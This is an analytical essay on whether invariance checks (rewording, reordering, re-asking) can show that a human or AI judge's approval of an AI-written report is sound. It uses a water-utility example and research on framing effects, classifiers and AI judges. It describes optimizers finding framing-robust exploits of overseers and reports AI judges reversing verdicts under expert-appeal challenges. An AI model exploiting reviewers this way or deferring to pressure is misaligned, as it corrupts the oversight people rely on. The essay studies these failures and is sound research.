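# Persuasion that survives rewording: why invariance checks on human judgment are necessary but not sufficient

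## What does an invariance check test, and what does failing one show?

An invariance check tests whether a person's judgment holds when the same content is presented again in different words, in a different order, or when the person is in a different state of mind. Psychologists have long used such checks to study how people choose. They can also be used in overseeing AI systems, where a person's approval often has to stand in for a correct answer that nobody has. If an AI system won that approval through clever phrasing, rewording the content may reveal it. The checks seem necessary, because an approval that disappears when only the wording changes did not rest on the content alone. But they may not be sufficient, because some persuasion might work in any wording.

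Suppose an AI system writes a report recommending that a city water utility replace an old pumping station instead of repairing it. A reviewer at the utility reads the report and approves it. Nobody can look up whether the recommendation is right, because the costs will come in over thirty years and nobody will see how the option the city rejects would have gone. The city has only the reviewer's approval to go on, and it has to decide how far to rely on it.

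The reviewer here is the judge, meaning the person whose verdict on an AI's output others rely on. Her verdict is an approval; in other settings it might be a score, or a choice between two drafts. It can depend on more than what the report contains, so it helps to write it as

V(content, wording, order, state).

An invariance check holds content fixed, varies one or more of wording, order and state, and tests whether V changes. Content is the facts, figures and arguments, wording is the sentences that express them, and order is the sequence in which the material appears. State is the judge's temporary condition, including tiredness, mood, time pressure and the time since she read the report. At the utility, a colleague might rewrite "fails in 15 years out of 100" as "runs without failure in 85 years out of 100", move the cost section ahead of the safety section, or hand the report back to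 the reviewer on a quiet morning a week later.

Invariance checks are worth running because the report may be the product of an optimizer, which is any process that searches for outputs the judge will favour. A developer who trains a model on reviewers' approvals has built an optimizer, and so has a clerk who generates fifty drafts and submits the one that test readers liked best, even if neither means to deceive anyone. Such a search can turn up an exploit, which is an input that gets a favourable verdict through something that does not bear on whether the verdict is right. An exploit is fragile if it stops working when someone rewords or reorders the input, or asks again when the judge is in another state, and framing-robust if it still works under all three changes. Invariance checks can catch fragile exploits but, by definition, cannot catch framing-robust ones.

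### The disease problem

Invariance checks rest on the principle that a rational preference between two options should not reverse when only their description changes. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, compared this to accurate perception, in which the relative height of two mountains should not reverse when the viewer moves. They then showed that preferences do reverse when the description changes. In short classroom questionnaires, students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia imagined a disease that would probably kill 600 people and chose between two programmes to fight it.

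One group of 152 people read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another 155 people read the same story with the outcomes given as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option. Only the wording had changed, since 400 people die if 200 of 600 live, but the share choosing the certain option fell by 50 percentage points. With groups of this size, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so chance does not explain the gap.

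Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point set by the wording, and that each further life gained or lost counts slightly less than the one before. Saving 200 lives for certain therefore feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600, while 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-thirds chance of 600. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, which suggests that better-educated reviewers would not be immune.

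The effect can be much smaller than the famous figures. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which each participant answered both wordings of a slightly modified version of the problem that made invariance checks famous. Among the 53 percent who passed a rather hard comprehension question, 71 percent chose the certain option in the "saved" wording and 55 percent chose it in the "die" wording. About 20 percent of this group showed the effect in their own pair of answers, so most of them would have passed an invariance check.

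Comparing separate groups shows how a wording affects a population of judges, while asking one judge twice shows whether her own verdict changed. But the judge asked twice remembers her first answer, and McKenzie and colleagues note that people often try to stay consistent with an earlier choice even when it was arbitrary. A reviewer who approves the pumping-station report on both readings may be approving it the second time to stay consistent with her first verdict.

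### Why a sound verdict should pass

A judge who relies only on the information in a report must pass an invariance check if the rewording preserves that information. Let I be the information that a version of the report gives her about whether the recommendation is right, and suppose her verdict depends on nothing else, so that V = f(I). If the original and the reworded version carry the same I, f must return the same verdict for both. So if her verdict differs systematically between them, either the versions did not carry the same information, or something besides information moved her, or both.

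A reviewer who fails the check by approving the original and rejecting the rewording may have been right the first time and misled by the new wording. McKenzie and colleagues stress that consistency requirements in general demand that a person's choices fit together but don't specify which choice to make. Passing is therefore necessary for a verdict to rest on the content alone, but not for it to be correct, since a judge can be right by luck.

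Failing the check also does not prove that anybody exploited the reviewer. She may miss a flaw in the cost estimates when tired and find it once rested, in which case her verdicts differ because of her tiredness, not because of a trick in the text. During a week's delay, she may also learn something about pumping stations, so that her second verdict is based on different information from her first.

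### What a choice of words gives away

An invariance check assumes that the two versions carry the same information, which is harder to achieve than it looks. Two statements are logically equivalent if the truth of each guarantees the truth of the other, as with "85 percent of patients survive" and "15 percent of patients die". Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that framing researchers were wrong to use this standard of equivalence. A listener learns the stated fact and also that the speaker chose to put it that way. Two wordings are information equivalent only if she can infer nothing relevant to her own decision from the speaker's choice between them.

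Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, put the point as a piece of elementary probability. Let C be some fact that matters to the choice, for instance that a treatment works better than the usual one, and let the speaker choose between wordings "A" and "B". Then

if P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), it follows that P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").

In a hypothetical example, a doctor describes a treatment's outcomes in terms of either survival or mortality. The doctor chooses survival 80 percent of the time when the treatment is better than usual and 40 percent of the time when it is not, and the patient initially thinks these two cases equally likely. A patient who hears "survival" should raise the probability that the treatment is better than usual to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two-thirds. A patient who hears "mortality" should lower it to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or one quarter. The two descriptions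 are logically equivalent, but a patient who reacted to them identically would be ignoring evidence.

Speakers do choose their words in this lopsided way. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants rolled a die six times and described the result. The die had either one black side and five white or five black and one white. When each colour came up three times, 83 percent described the outcome in terms of black if the die had one black side, compared with 36 percent if it had five. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected. In another experiment, participants read about either a brilliant or a hopeless research team. Both teams had the same ratio of successes to failures, but those who read about the brilliant team were much more likely to report its record as a success rate.

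Listeners pick this up. Sher and McKenzie gave participants one full glass of water and one empty one, had them pour from one into the other, and asked for either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Those who heard "half-empty" more often handed over the glass that had started out full. The inference alone seems able to produce a framing effect. McKenzie and colleagues describe a study by Leong and others in which people read that a basketball player either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots, then estimated how a typical player shoots. Another group read the player's full record, hits and misses together, along with one of these estimates. They rated him higher when the estimate came from someone who had read "made", although they had seen no slanted wording themselves. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the same account of ground beef, saying that "75% lean" implies such beef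 is typically less lean than that, and that shoppers are sensible to take this into account.

With simple descriptions like these, a verdict that shifts with the wording may show only that the judge was listening carefully. It is much less clear whether this objection applies to the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie considered whether the wordings there leak anything important and said they did not know. They did find a hint of leakage when they gave participants full descriptions of both programmes and asked them to brief a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81 percent described that option in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. But participants mostly described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, whereas in the original problem both options are worded the same way. McKenzie and colleagues still regard leakage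 in such problems as not well established.

Another objection is that the disease problem does not hold content fixed. "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, and some readers may take it to mean at least 200. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study by Kühberger in which the effect disappeared when the certain option stated both outcomes. They doubt the "at least" explanation because the same pattern of choices appears in gambles about money, where that reading is implausible. The objection still matters for designing invariance checks, because a paraphrase that omits half of a comparison changes the information given.

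Order can carry meaning too. Igou's *Judgments and decisions based on attempts to disambiguate the given information* extends the argument about conversational rules to the order of information. If a reviewer assumes that engineers put the most serious point first and sees safety listed before cost, she will conclude, rightly or wrongly, that safety is the more serious concern.

Experimenters can partly fix this by choosing the wording at random. Then P("A" | C) equals P("A" | not C), and the wording gives no information about C. But the judge has to know that the wording was random and take that into account. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six preregistered experiments, with 1,211 participants, that tested how well people make this adjustment. Making the speaker and listener competitors consistently shrank the framing effect, while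 limiting the speaker's freedom to choose the wording did so only occasionally. People apparently discount a rival's choice of words more readily than a choice the speaker was hardly free to make, so a utility should not assume that just telling its reviewer a colleague picked the wording at random will stop her from reading things into it.

Suppose an optimizer searching for approvals settles on talk of "failures" because that wording wins approval, and would do so whether or not the station needed replacing. The wording is then equally probable in both cases, so by the formula above it carries no information about the station. A reviewer who reads it as an engineer's warning is applying a habit that is good only when the choice of words depends on the facts. The leakage objection relies on the same condition. It follows from the formula, though not from any measurement, that the objection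 is limited in how far it can excuse a changed verdict on an optimized report.

### Questions that the content leaves open

According to the other objection, the versions do carry the same information, but that information doesn't determine a single verdict. Standard theories of rational choice assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. McKenzie and colleagues see no good reason why rational people's values should be that precise. Someone may value a hat at between 10 and 20 dollars without having an exact figure in mind.

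Their arithmetic also applies to the pumping station. Suppose the city values a point of reliability at between two and three points of savings, and has not set a more exact weight. Replacement scores 5 on reliability and 5 on savings, while repair scores 4 and 7.5. With a weight of two, repair wins by 15.5 to 15. With a weight of three, replacement wins by 20 to 19.5. The city's values therefore don't determine which option is better. If the reviewer approves replacement when the wording emphasizes breakdowns and rejects it when the wording emphasizes water bills, neither verdict is a mistake. Making the repair slightly cheaper would still leave the choice unsettled, because the gap is in the city's values. If the city were exactly indifferent, any small saving would decide it.

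The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes a bolder case. He argues that when a person's values conflict and she has no principle for ranking them, rationality calls for looking at the problem from more than one side, and she may reasonably value the same outcome differently depending on how it is described. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate such conflict with Sartre's student, torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying home to support his mother. Bermúdez's argument concerns people who know that both descriptions fit a single outcome. He does not use it to defend the responses to the disease problem, and McKenzie and colleagues add that it would take much work to show that any particular framing effect reflects this kind of reasoning. His argument would defend a reviewer who has both versions of the report in front of her and can explain why "securing the supply" and "spending ratepayers'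 money" lead her toward different judgments. It is a much weaker defense of a reviewer who saw only one version and doesn't know that the other would have changed her mind.

The evidence suggests that showing these reviewers both versions and asking them is not a reliable way to tell them apart. Kahneman and Tversky maintained that people who fall for framing effects wish they had not, but McKenzie and colleagues found little support for this beyond anecdote. In one of their experiments, participants rated beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45 percent gave different ratings. When participants saw the descriptions side by side and could revise their ratings, 15 percent of all participants changed an answer. After arguments for and against consistency, 2 percent did. Those who had been inconsistent also rated inconsistency as more reasonable than the others did, at 6.4 against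 3.3 on an 11-point scale. They may have thought it through, or they may equally have been defending what they had just done, and a rating of reasonableness cannot distinguish the two.

Some inconsistencies do prove an error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together: a sure gain of $240 or a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and a sure loss of $750 or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. The most popular pair, chosen by 73 percent, was the sure gain with the risky loss. Only 3 percent chose the risky gain with the sure loss. Combined, the popular pair gives a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When 86 other people saw the combined options, all of them chose the better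 pair. Neither vague values nor inferences about the speaker can justify the popular choice. Arithmetic exposes the error by serving as an answer key, an independent way to know which verdict is correct, but the utility has no answer key for its pumping station.

### When a changed verdict counts as a failure

Despite these objections, passing an invariance check is still necessary when two conditions hold. First, the versions must carry the same information for this judge, including whatever she can properly infer from someone's choice of words and order. Second, her question must have one right verdict, given that information and the values she is supposed to apply. A verdict that rests on the information alone then cannot differ systematically between versions, so a systematic difference shows that something else influenced it.

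The utility can come close to meeting both. It can print the complementary figures together in every version (fails in 15 years out of 100, runs without failure in 85) and vary the language around them. It can also ask the reviewer two separate questions. Whether the repaired station will last twenty years has one right answer, even if nobody knows it yet, but whether replacement is worth the money may not. If the reviewer's verdict on the second question changes between versions, that is a reason for the city to decide what it values before it blames the report.

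The word "systematically" also matters, because people's judgments vary even when the wording doesn't. A reviewer who reads the same report twice may answer differently the second time, since small things about her day will have changed. Suppose she approves a report of this quality 70 percent of the time, with each reading independent of the last. Two readings of the same version will then disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 percent. Now suppose that rewording the report cuts her approval rate to 40 percent. A reading of the original and a reading of the reworded version will disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54 percent. It is hard to tell these two cases apart from a single pair of readings.

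A failure is therefore a difference between rates that goes in the same direction when the comparison is repeated. Detecting a drop from 70 to 40 percent takes about forty readings of each version, given the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent chance of catching the effect. No single reviewer can supply forty fresh readings of one report, so the utility would need many reviewers, and the result would describe reviewers in general more than the woman who signed the approval. Scatter still makes a single reviewer's verdict a weak guide, but it is not evidence that the wording influenced the verdict.

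If the approval rate stays level across every version, the check has detected no effect of wording, order or state on the verdict. The reviewer could be approving because the report's case is good, but could equally be approving because of something mistaken or irrelevant that appears in every version. The thesis examined here is that passing therefore does not show that the verdict is sound.

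## Why can a mistaken verdict pass every check?

Suppose the water utility's reviewer approves every report. Her verdict doesn't change if someone rewords a report, reorders its sections, or asks her again after she has slept. She passes every possible invariance check but also approves every bad report, so passing doesn't guarantee that a verdict is correct. She is right 60 percent of the time if 60 percent of the reports deserve approval, and 10 percent of the time if only 10 percent do, with a perfect record on the checks in both cases.

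The same counterexample appears in research on machine classifiers. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. It is perfectly robust in the usual sense, because no alteration can change its answer, but it also gives that answer when somebody replaces the input with something entirely different.

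In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use two probabilities to extend the point to judges. S is the probability that a verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged. R is the probability that a verdict changes after an edit that changes the correct verdict. The judge who approves everything has S = 1 and R = 0. They also prove that a judge can have any combination of S and R between 0 and 1, so even when S = 1, R can be anything from 0 to 1. Their proof uses an artificial judge who answers at random, with a separate probability for each kind of edit, so it shows which combinations are possible but not how S and R are related in real judges.

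A reviewer who approves every report would pass the checks, but a colleague could easily catch her by handing her an absurd one. A reviewer who approves every report that recommends new equipment and rejects every report that recommends repairs would pass just as easily, and nobody would suspect her of approving everything because she would turn down plenty of reports.

### Errors that every version shares

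An invariance check groups versions of the same content and compares the judge's verdicts within each group. The pumping-station report and its rewordings form one group, and a report on a leaking reservoir would start another. The check never compares a verdict with the correct one, because nobody knows which verdict is correct.

Suppose the pumping-station report leaves out the cost of demolishing the old building. Every faithful rewording leaves it out too, because adding the cost would change the content. If the reviewer doesn't notice the omission, she approves all the versions, and her approvals agree because the same omission led to each of them. She could also hold a mistaken belief of her own, such as that no pumping station lasts beyond forty years, and she would apply it to every version, whichever day she read it.

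A perfect record on the checks still leaves room for many mistakes. If ten reports can each be approved or rejected, there are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to give each report a single consistent verdict, and all of them pass every check. If each report has one correct verdict, all but one of these 1,024 combinations contain at least one mistake, and one is wrong about all ten reports.

A failed check gives a lower bound on the number of errors. If the reviewer approves five of eight versions and rejects three, and the same verdict is correct for all eight, then at least three of her verdicts are wrong. In general, if she approves k of n such versions, at least min(k, n − k) of her verdicts are wrong. When she gives every version the same verdict, this minimum is zero, and her verdicts are either all right or all wrong.

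Passing can still be evidence that a verdict is right. Suppose that 70 percent of the reviewer's first verdicts are right, that 95 percent of the right ones hold across all versions, and that only half of the wrong ones do. A verdict that holds is then right with probability

0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82.

If wrong verdicts hold as often as right ones, the probability stays at 0.70 and the check has added nothing. The value of a pass therefore depends on the share of mistaken verdicts that are unstable, and an optimizer that selects for approvals that hold would leave fewer unstable mistakes to catch. The utility cannot estimate that share from the checks alone and would need some reports with known answers.

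### How repetition can strengthen a mistake

If the reviewer gives scores instead of approvals, the same argument becomes one about measurement. Write each score as

score = merit + shared bias + noise.

Merit is the score the report deserves. Shared bias is whatever pushes her score up or down by the same amount in every version. Noise is the part that varies from one reading to the next and averages out to zero. Suppose the report deserves 5 out of 10, the shared bias is +3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Her score on a single reading will then be around 8.

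As a precaution, the utility might present the report eight times, in different words and on different days. If the noise is independent across readings, the average will again be about 8, with a standard error of 1/√8, or about 0.35, and a 95 percent interval of roughly 7.3 to 8.7. The true merit of 5 is more than eight standard errors below the average. An analyst who treated the interval as a range for the report's merit would be confident and wrong, because the interval measures only the noise.

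Suppose the utility accepts any report that scores at least 7. This report should fail, but with a single reading the utility accepts it about 84 percent of the time. It rejects the report the rest of the time only because noise pulls the score below 7. Averaging eight readings reduces that noise, so the utility accepts the report 99.8 percent of the time.

Averaging brings the score slightly closer to the truth on the whole. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the noise variance divided by the number of readings, so it falls from 9 + 1 = 10 with one reading to 9 + 1/8 = 9.125 with eight. Its square root, the typical error, falls from 3.16 points to 3.02, and more readings cannot bring it below 3.

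Rewording can reveal bias that plain repetition misses when part of the bias depends on the words. Suppose 2 of the 3 extra points come from an alarming phrase that appears in only half the versions. Those versions will average 8 and the rest will average 6, so the utility has a reason to investigate the phrase and discount its effect. But the remaining extra point raises the score of every version, so comparing versions cannot reveal it.

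### Why reliability is only a ceiling

Psychologists who design tests use the term reliability for the share of the variation in scores that would come out the same on a second reading. Stability is necessary for accuracy because a score's correlation with the truth can be at most the square root of its reliability. If a judge's scores have a reliability of 0.49, for instance, their correlation with the merit of the reports cannot be above 0.7.

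The rule follows from the score model. Let T be the merit of a report, let B be the stable part of its score (merit plus shared bias), and let X be the full score, with noise that is unrelated to either T or B. The reliability is then Var(B)/Var(X). Since the noise contributes nothing to the covariance with merit,

corr(X, T) = corr(B, T) × √reliability.

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the left side is at most the square root of the reliability. The two are equal only if the stable part of the score correlates perfectly with merit. Presenting the reports again gives an estimate of reliability but no information about corr(B, T).

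A reviewer who ranks reports by length will prefer a forty-page report to a ten-page one every time, so her reliability is 1 and the ceiling on her correlation with merit is also 1. If length is unrelated to merit, her actual correlation is 0. Rewording would expose her only if it changed the lengths enough to change the ranking, and a colleague who rewrites each report sentence by sentence will leave the forty-page report far longer than the other.

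Real judges will usually fall somewhere between this reviewer and a perfect one. Suppose that across many reports merit has a variance of 4, the bias has a variance of 4 and is unrelated to merit, and noise has a variance of 1. Reliability is 8/9, or 0.89, which most people would consider good, and the ceiling on the correlation with merit is 0.94. The actual correlation is 4/(2 × 3), or 0.67. Averaging eight readings of each report raises reliability to 0.98 but the correlation only to 0.70.

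A bias that is the same for every report, such as the +3 in the earlier example, doesn't affect this correlation. A reviewer who adds 3 to every score ranks the reports perfectly and still lets too many past the threshold. So even a correlation of 1 would not show that her approvals are right.

Errors that cluster can also make a judge look more reliable. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had an AI judge mark 210 answers to science questions, each against a ten-point checklist. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct marks were known. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge credited 10.4 percent of the absent points and missed 0.1 percent of the present ones. A standard coefficient of consistency was almost the same for the judge's marks (0.5223) as for the correct marks (0.5231). Random errors at the same rates lowered the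 coefficient to 0.47 on average, but the judge's errors clustered in particular answers and questions, which raised it again.

This coefficient measures how consistently the ten points rank the answers, which is related to, but not the same as, the reliability that repeated readings would give. With only 13 questions left in the analysis, the true difference between the two values could be about 0.07 in either direction. But the mechanism does carry over, because when a judge is too generous to one answer on several points at once, the excess looks like a stable difference in quality between that answer and the others.

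The reviewer who ranks by length is also more plausible than she seems. Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, and tested them on public sets of paired answers that developers use to validate AI judges. The predictors picked the preferred answer in 55 to 67 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The highest figure, 67.4 percent, was for MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers on which people had voted. Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether the voters were responding to surface features or to something they had good reason to prefer that happened to accompany those features.

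They also measured S and R for seven AI judges that decided whether a claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the format, the register or the order of clauses. Others made the claim bolder, such as by removing a "may" or widening the population it covered. Three people labelled all 478 edited items without knowing which sentence had been edited, and an item counted only if most of them agreed that the edit had the intended effect. The researchers set each judge's cut-off so that it kept its verdict on at least 90 percent of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5 percent of these but changed it on only 31.9 percent of the edits that should have changed it.

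A sensitivity check uses edits that ought to change the verdict, such as inflating a claim. The two steadiest of the seven judges, each of which held its verdict on 97.9 percent of the harmless edits, reacted least to these edits, at 16.8 and 9.3 percent. Seven judges are too few to establish a trend, and some of the insensitivity may come from the grading scale, since a judge can notice a change that is too small to move its grade past the cut-off. Even so, a utility that chose its AI judge by steadiness alone would have picked one of the two that responded least to inflated claims.

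### Classifiers that were too stable

Image recognition researchers faced a version of this problem several years earlier. Engineers had found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a classifier change its answer, and they worked to make classifiers steadier. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued that classifiers also had the opposite fault, in that a picture could change into something else entirely without changing the classifier's answer.

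To demonstrate this, they built a network that can run backwards. It converts a photograph into a long list of numbers from which it can recover the photograph exactly. Only the first part of the list, one number for each of the 1,000 categories in a large photo collection called ImageNet, determines the classification. They combined those 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network's error rate on the test photographs was 29.5 percent, within the range of 24.7 to 30.4 percent for four comparable networks. A search procedure produced nearly the same effect in a standard network that cannot run backwards.

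Jacobsen and colleagues traced the fault partly to training, which rewards a network for finding features that predict the label and gives it no incentive to use the others. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, each with one added pixel whose position gave away the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training images. When they removed the pixel, it got 73.8 percent wrong, although the digits were still legible. The network would have looked consistent and accurate in any check that redrew the digits but left the pixel in place. A revised training method cut the error rate from 57.1 to 34.7 percent in their own type of network.

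Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested classifiers whose stability other researchers had proved mathematically. One classifier, which read handwritten digits, was proved to give the correct label on at least 87 percent of test images however they were altered, as long as no pixel changed by more than 40 percent of the range from black to white. The proof assumed that changes within this limit would leave the digit the same.

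They looked for cases where that assumption fails. For each of 100 images, a program found the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like it, within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. At least 70 percent of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37 percent of the program's images and 88 percent of those altered by hand.

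The classifier kept its original answer on 96 percent of the program's images but matched the people's labels on only 63 percent. On the handmade images, it matched them on 12 percent. The proof contained no error, and the classifier was as stable as promised, but that stability extended to images that no longer showed the same digit.

Making classifiers steadier also made them worse in this respect. Among the program's images that people had relabelled, an ordinary network matched the new labels 51 percent of the time, compared with 8 to 27 percent for five networks designed to resist small changes. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks to withstand larger and larger changes, the networks' agreement with people on these images fell.

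They give a general reason for this. To learn to treat close images alike, the network needs some measure of how far apart two images are. A measure that always placed images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits would already amount to a perfect classifier, so building such a measure is as hard as the original task. Similarly, a colleague who writes versions of the pumping-station report has to know which details matter in order to leave them alone. His task is easier, though, because he can keep every figure and argument in place without knowing whether the station needs replacing.

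Training on both types of altered image can reduce the trade-off. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained a small digit-reading network to resist imperceptible changes. Its accuracy on images with such changes rose from 0 to 88.9 percent, but its accuracy on images whose digit had really changed fell from 80.0 to 57.9 percent. When they trained on both types of image together, the network reached 79.0 and 71.0 percent respectively. The joint training relied on labels from ten people who had looked at the changed digits. In a related experiment, labels generated by the program made the networks much worse. The improvement therefore required correct labels, which people can supply by looking at a digit but nobody at the utility can supply for a thirty-year investment.

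These experiments changed the content, which an invariance check never does. They are still relevant to such checks because a record of unchanged answers looks the same whether the judge is following the content or ignoring it. The failure rates apply only to image classifiers, and mostly to one easy set of digit images that Tramèr and colleagues chose because it was the only one on which strong robustness was attainable.

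### Stable AI judges that gave way when challenged

Passing a set of checks also doesn't show how a judge will respond to a change the set did not include. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested this with two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, as judges. Each model chose the better answer in each of 100 pairs from two standard collections of chatbot responses. The researchers then asked again in several ways, without changing the answers being compared.

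Repeating the original question changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and asking the judge to reconsider in neutral terms changed none. For each verdict, the judge then received a challenge that favoured the rejected answer. Some challenges expressed doubt, some cited experts who disagreed, and some offered reasons. Overall, 49 percent of verdicts reversed under these challenges, and 74 percent did under the appeal to experts.

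Human preferences, though an imperfect standard, suggest that most of the reversals were not improvements. Among the reversals that Dutta and Moharir could compare with human preferences, 64 percent moved away from the answer people had preferred. The judges' agreement with people fell from 67 percent to 48 percent under the appeal to experts. A reversal could still be a correction, since the challenge may bring up something the judge had overlooked.

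A second experiment did not support the conclusion that a challenger could steer these judges to any verdict. In the first experiment, every challenge favoured the answer the judge had rejected, so any reversal counted as a move in the challenger's direction. In the second, the researchers chose which answer to favour without regard to the judge's verdict. The judges reversed 19.4 percent of their verdicts and ended up with the favoured answer 49.4 percent of the time, compared with 51.3 percent after neutral reconsideration. If neutral reconsideration again left the original verdicts unchanged, about 9 verdicts in 100 moved towards the favoured answer and about 11 moved away from it. The judges seem to have reacted more to being challenged than to which answer the challenge favoured.

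The results of the two experiments do not quite agree. About half the challenges in the second one must have favoured the answer the judge had rejected. If 49 percent of those had succeeded, about 24 verdicts in 100 should have moved towards the favoured answer, but only 9 did. The 49 percent is therefore best read as the result of one stress test, not as a general rate at which stable verdicts are reversed. Both experiments nevertheless found far more reversals than repetition or neutral reconsideration had produced.

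Much of this does not transfer to people. The researchers set the models to give their most probable answer each time, so a repeated question was almost bound to get the same reply. Human reviewers have no such setting, so a person who gives the same verdict a week later has passed a harder test. People also tend to stand by a choice they have already made, as McKenzie and colleagues noted of framing experiments, while chatbots are known to defer to the user. A human reviewer might therefore reverse less often under the same challenge, or for different reasons. Dutta and Moharir tested no human judges. They also never reworded the answers being compared, so the verdicts that stayed stable had passed only part of an invariance check.

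## What makes a stable verdict an exploit when there is no answer key?

When the reviewer approves every version of the pumping-station report and nobody has an answer key, it is unclear what we add by saying that the report exploited her. If no observation could count for or against the claim, a city official could make it about any verdict he disliked.

Two imaginary cases help sort out the possible answers. In each, a report convinces the reviewer that the station would fail within twenty years if the city only repaired it, and she keeps that view however a colleague rewrites the report. The selective report describes three stations of the same design that failed after a repair and omits thirty that did not, and its conclusion is false because this station would have lasted. The fabricated report invents an accident at a neighbouring utility, but its conclusion happens to be true because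 undiscovered corrosion is weakening the foundations.

### The case for taking her at her word

According to the deflationary reply, a view that survives every rewording, reordering and change of mood may simply be what the person thinks. The reviewer's opinions all have causes, such as her training or a flood she lived through, but they are still hers. People also use steadiness to tell a conviction from a whim. If she gives the same answer on Monday morning and Friday night, however a colleague words the question, it is hard to see what more he could need to call it her view.

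The reply also protects her from people who would like to overrule her, since talk of manipulation can become a way to dismiss what people choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) includes a complaint of this kind by Sarah Skwire about a book in which George Akerlof and Robert Shiller call a range of sales practices manipulative. Skwire suggests that they use the label because consumers then make choices that Akerlof and Shiller find irrational.

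Steady behaviour is a poor guide to what someone wants if she has a steady bias. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that if a systematic bias repeatedly keeps a person from choosing what she prefers, an observer may conclude that she doesn't prefer it. For example, someone who resolves every evening to exercise but stays in bed every morning behaves consistently, but her mornings don't show what she wants. To address this, the researchers wrote a program that infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together, but they had to specify what kind of bias it should look for.

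Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward function R, which records how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Even a record of what she would do in every situation therefore rules out no reward function.

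Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Among the simplest are that she wants exactly what she does, that she acts without wanting anything, and that she wants the opposite of what she does and always fails to get it. The deflationary reply assumes the first, which is the natural choice, but neither her verdicts nor simplicity favours it over the others. The reply therefore rests on an assumption about people, as does the accusation of exploitation.

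The proof covers only what an observer can learn from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Her call is consistent with both explanations, but we could distinguish them if we knew how she reached her decision. For the reviewer, the corresponding evidence is which parts of the report persuaded her and whether they had anything to do with the station.

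### A fact that nobody can look up

Even if the deflationary reply is right that the verdict is hers, she can sincerely hold a false view that a misleading report gave her. How long a repaired station would last depends on its concrete, its pumps and the load on them, whatever she thinks. If the city replaces the station, nobody will find out, but the question still has a right answer, as does the question of how many people stood in a town square at noon on some day in 1850. On questions like these, the claim that a stable verdict is mistaken has a clear meaning even without a test.

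Whether a verdict is an exploit depends on how it came about, so its truth alone can't settle the question. An honest report might gather every available record, weigh them fairly, and wrongly conclude that the repair would fail because the records missed something. The reviewer who accepts it is wrong, but nobody has exploited her. The fabricated report leaves her with a true belief, but she would have believed it just as firmly if the foundations had been sound. The facts still matter because they determine which considerations bear on the verdict.

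### Influence that bypasses reasoning

Philosophers who study manipulation have mostly looked at how the influence works. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer an influential definition of manipulation as hidden influence, which the person isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits many effects of wording, since people rarely notice that "saved" is swaying them. It also fits the selective report, because the reviewer doesn't know that thirty stations are missing.

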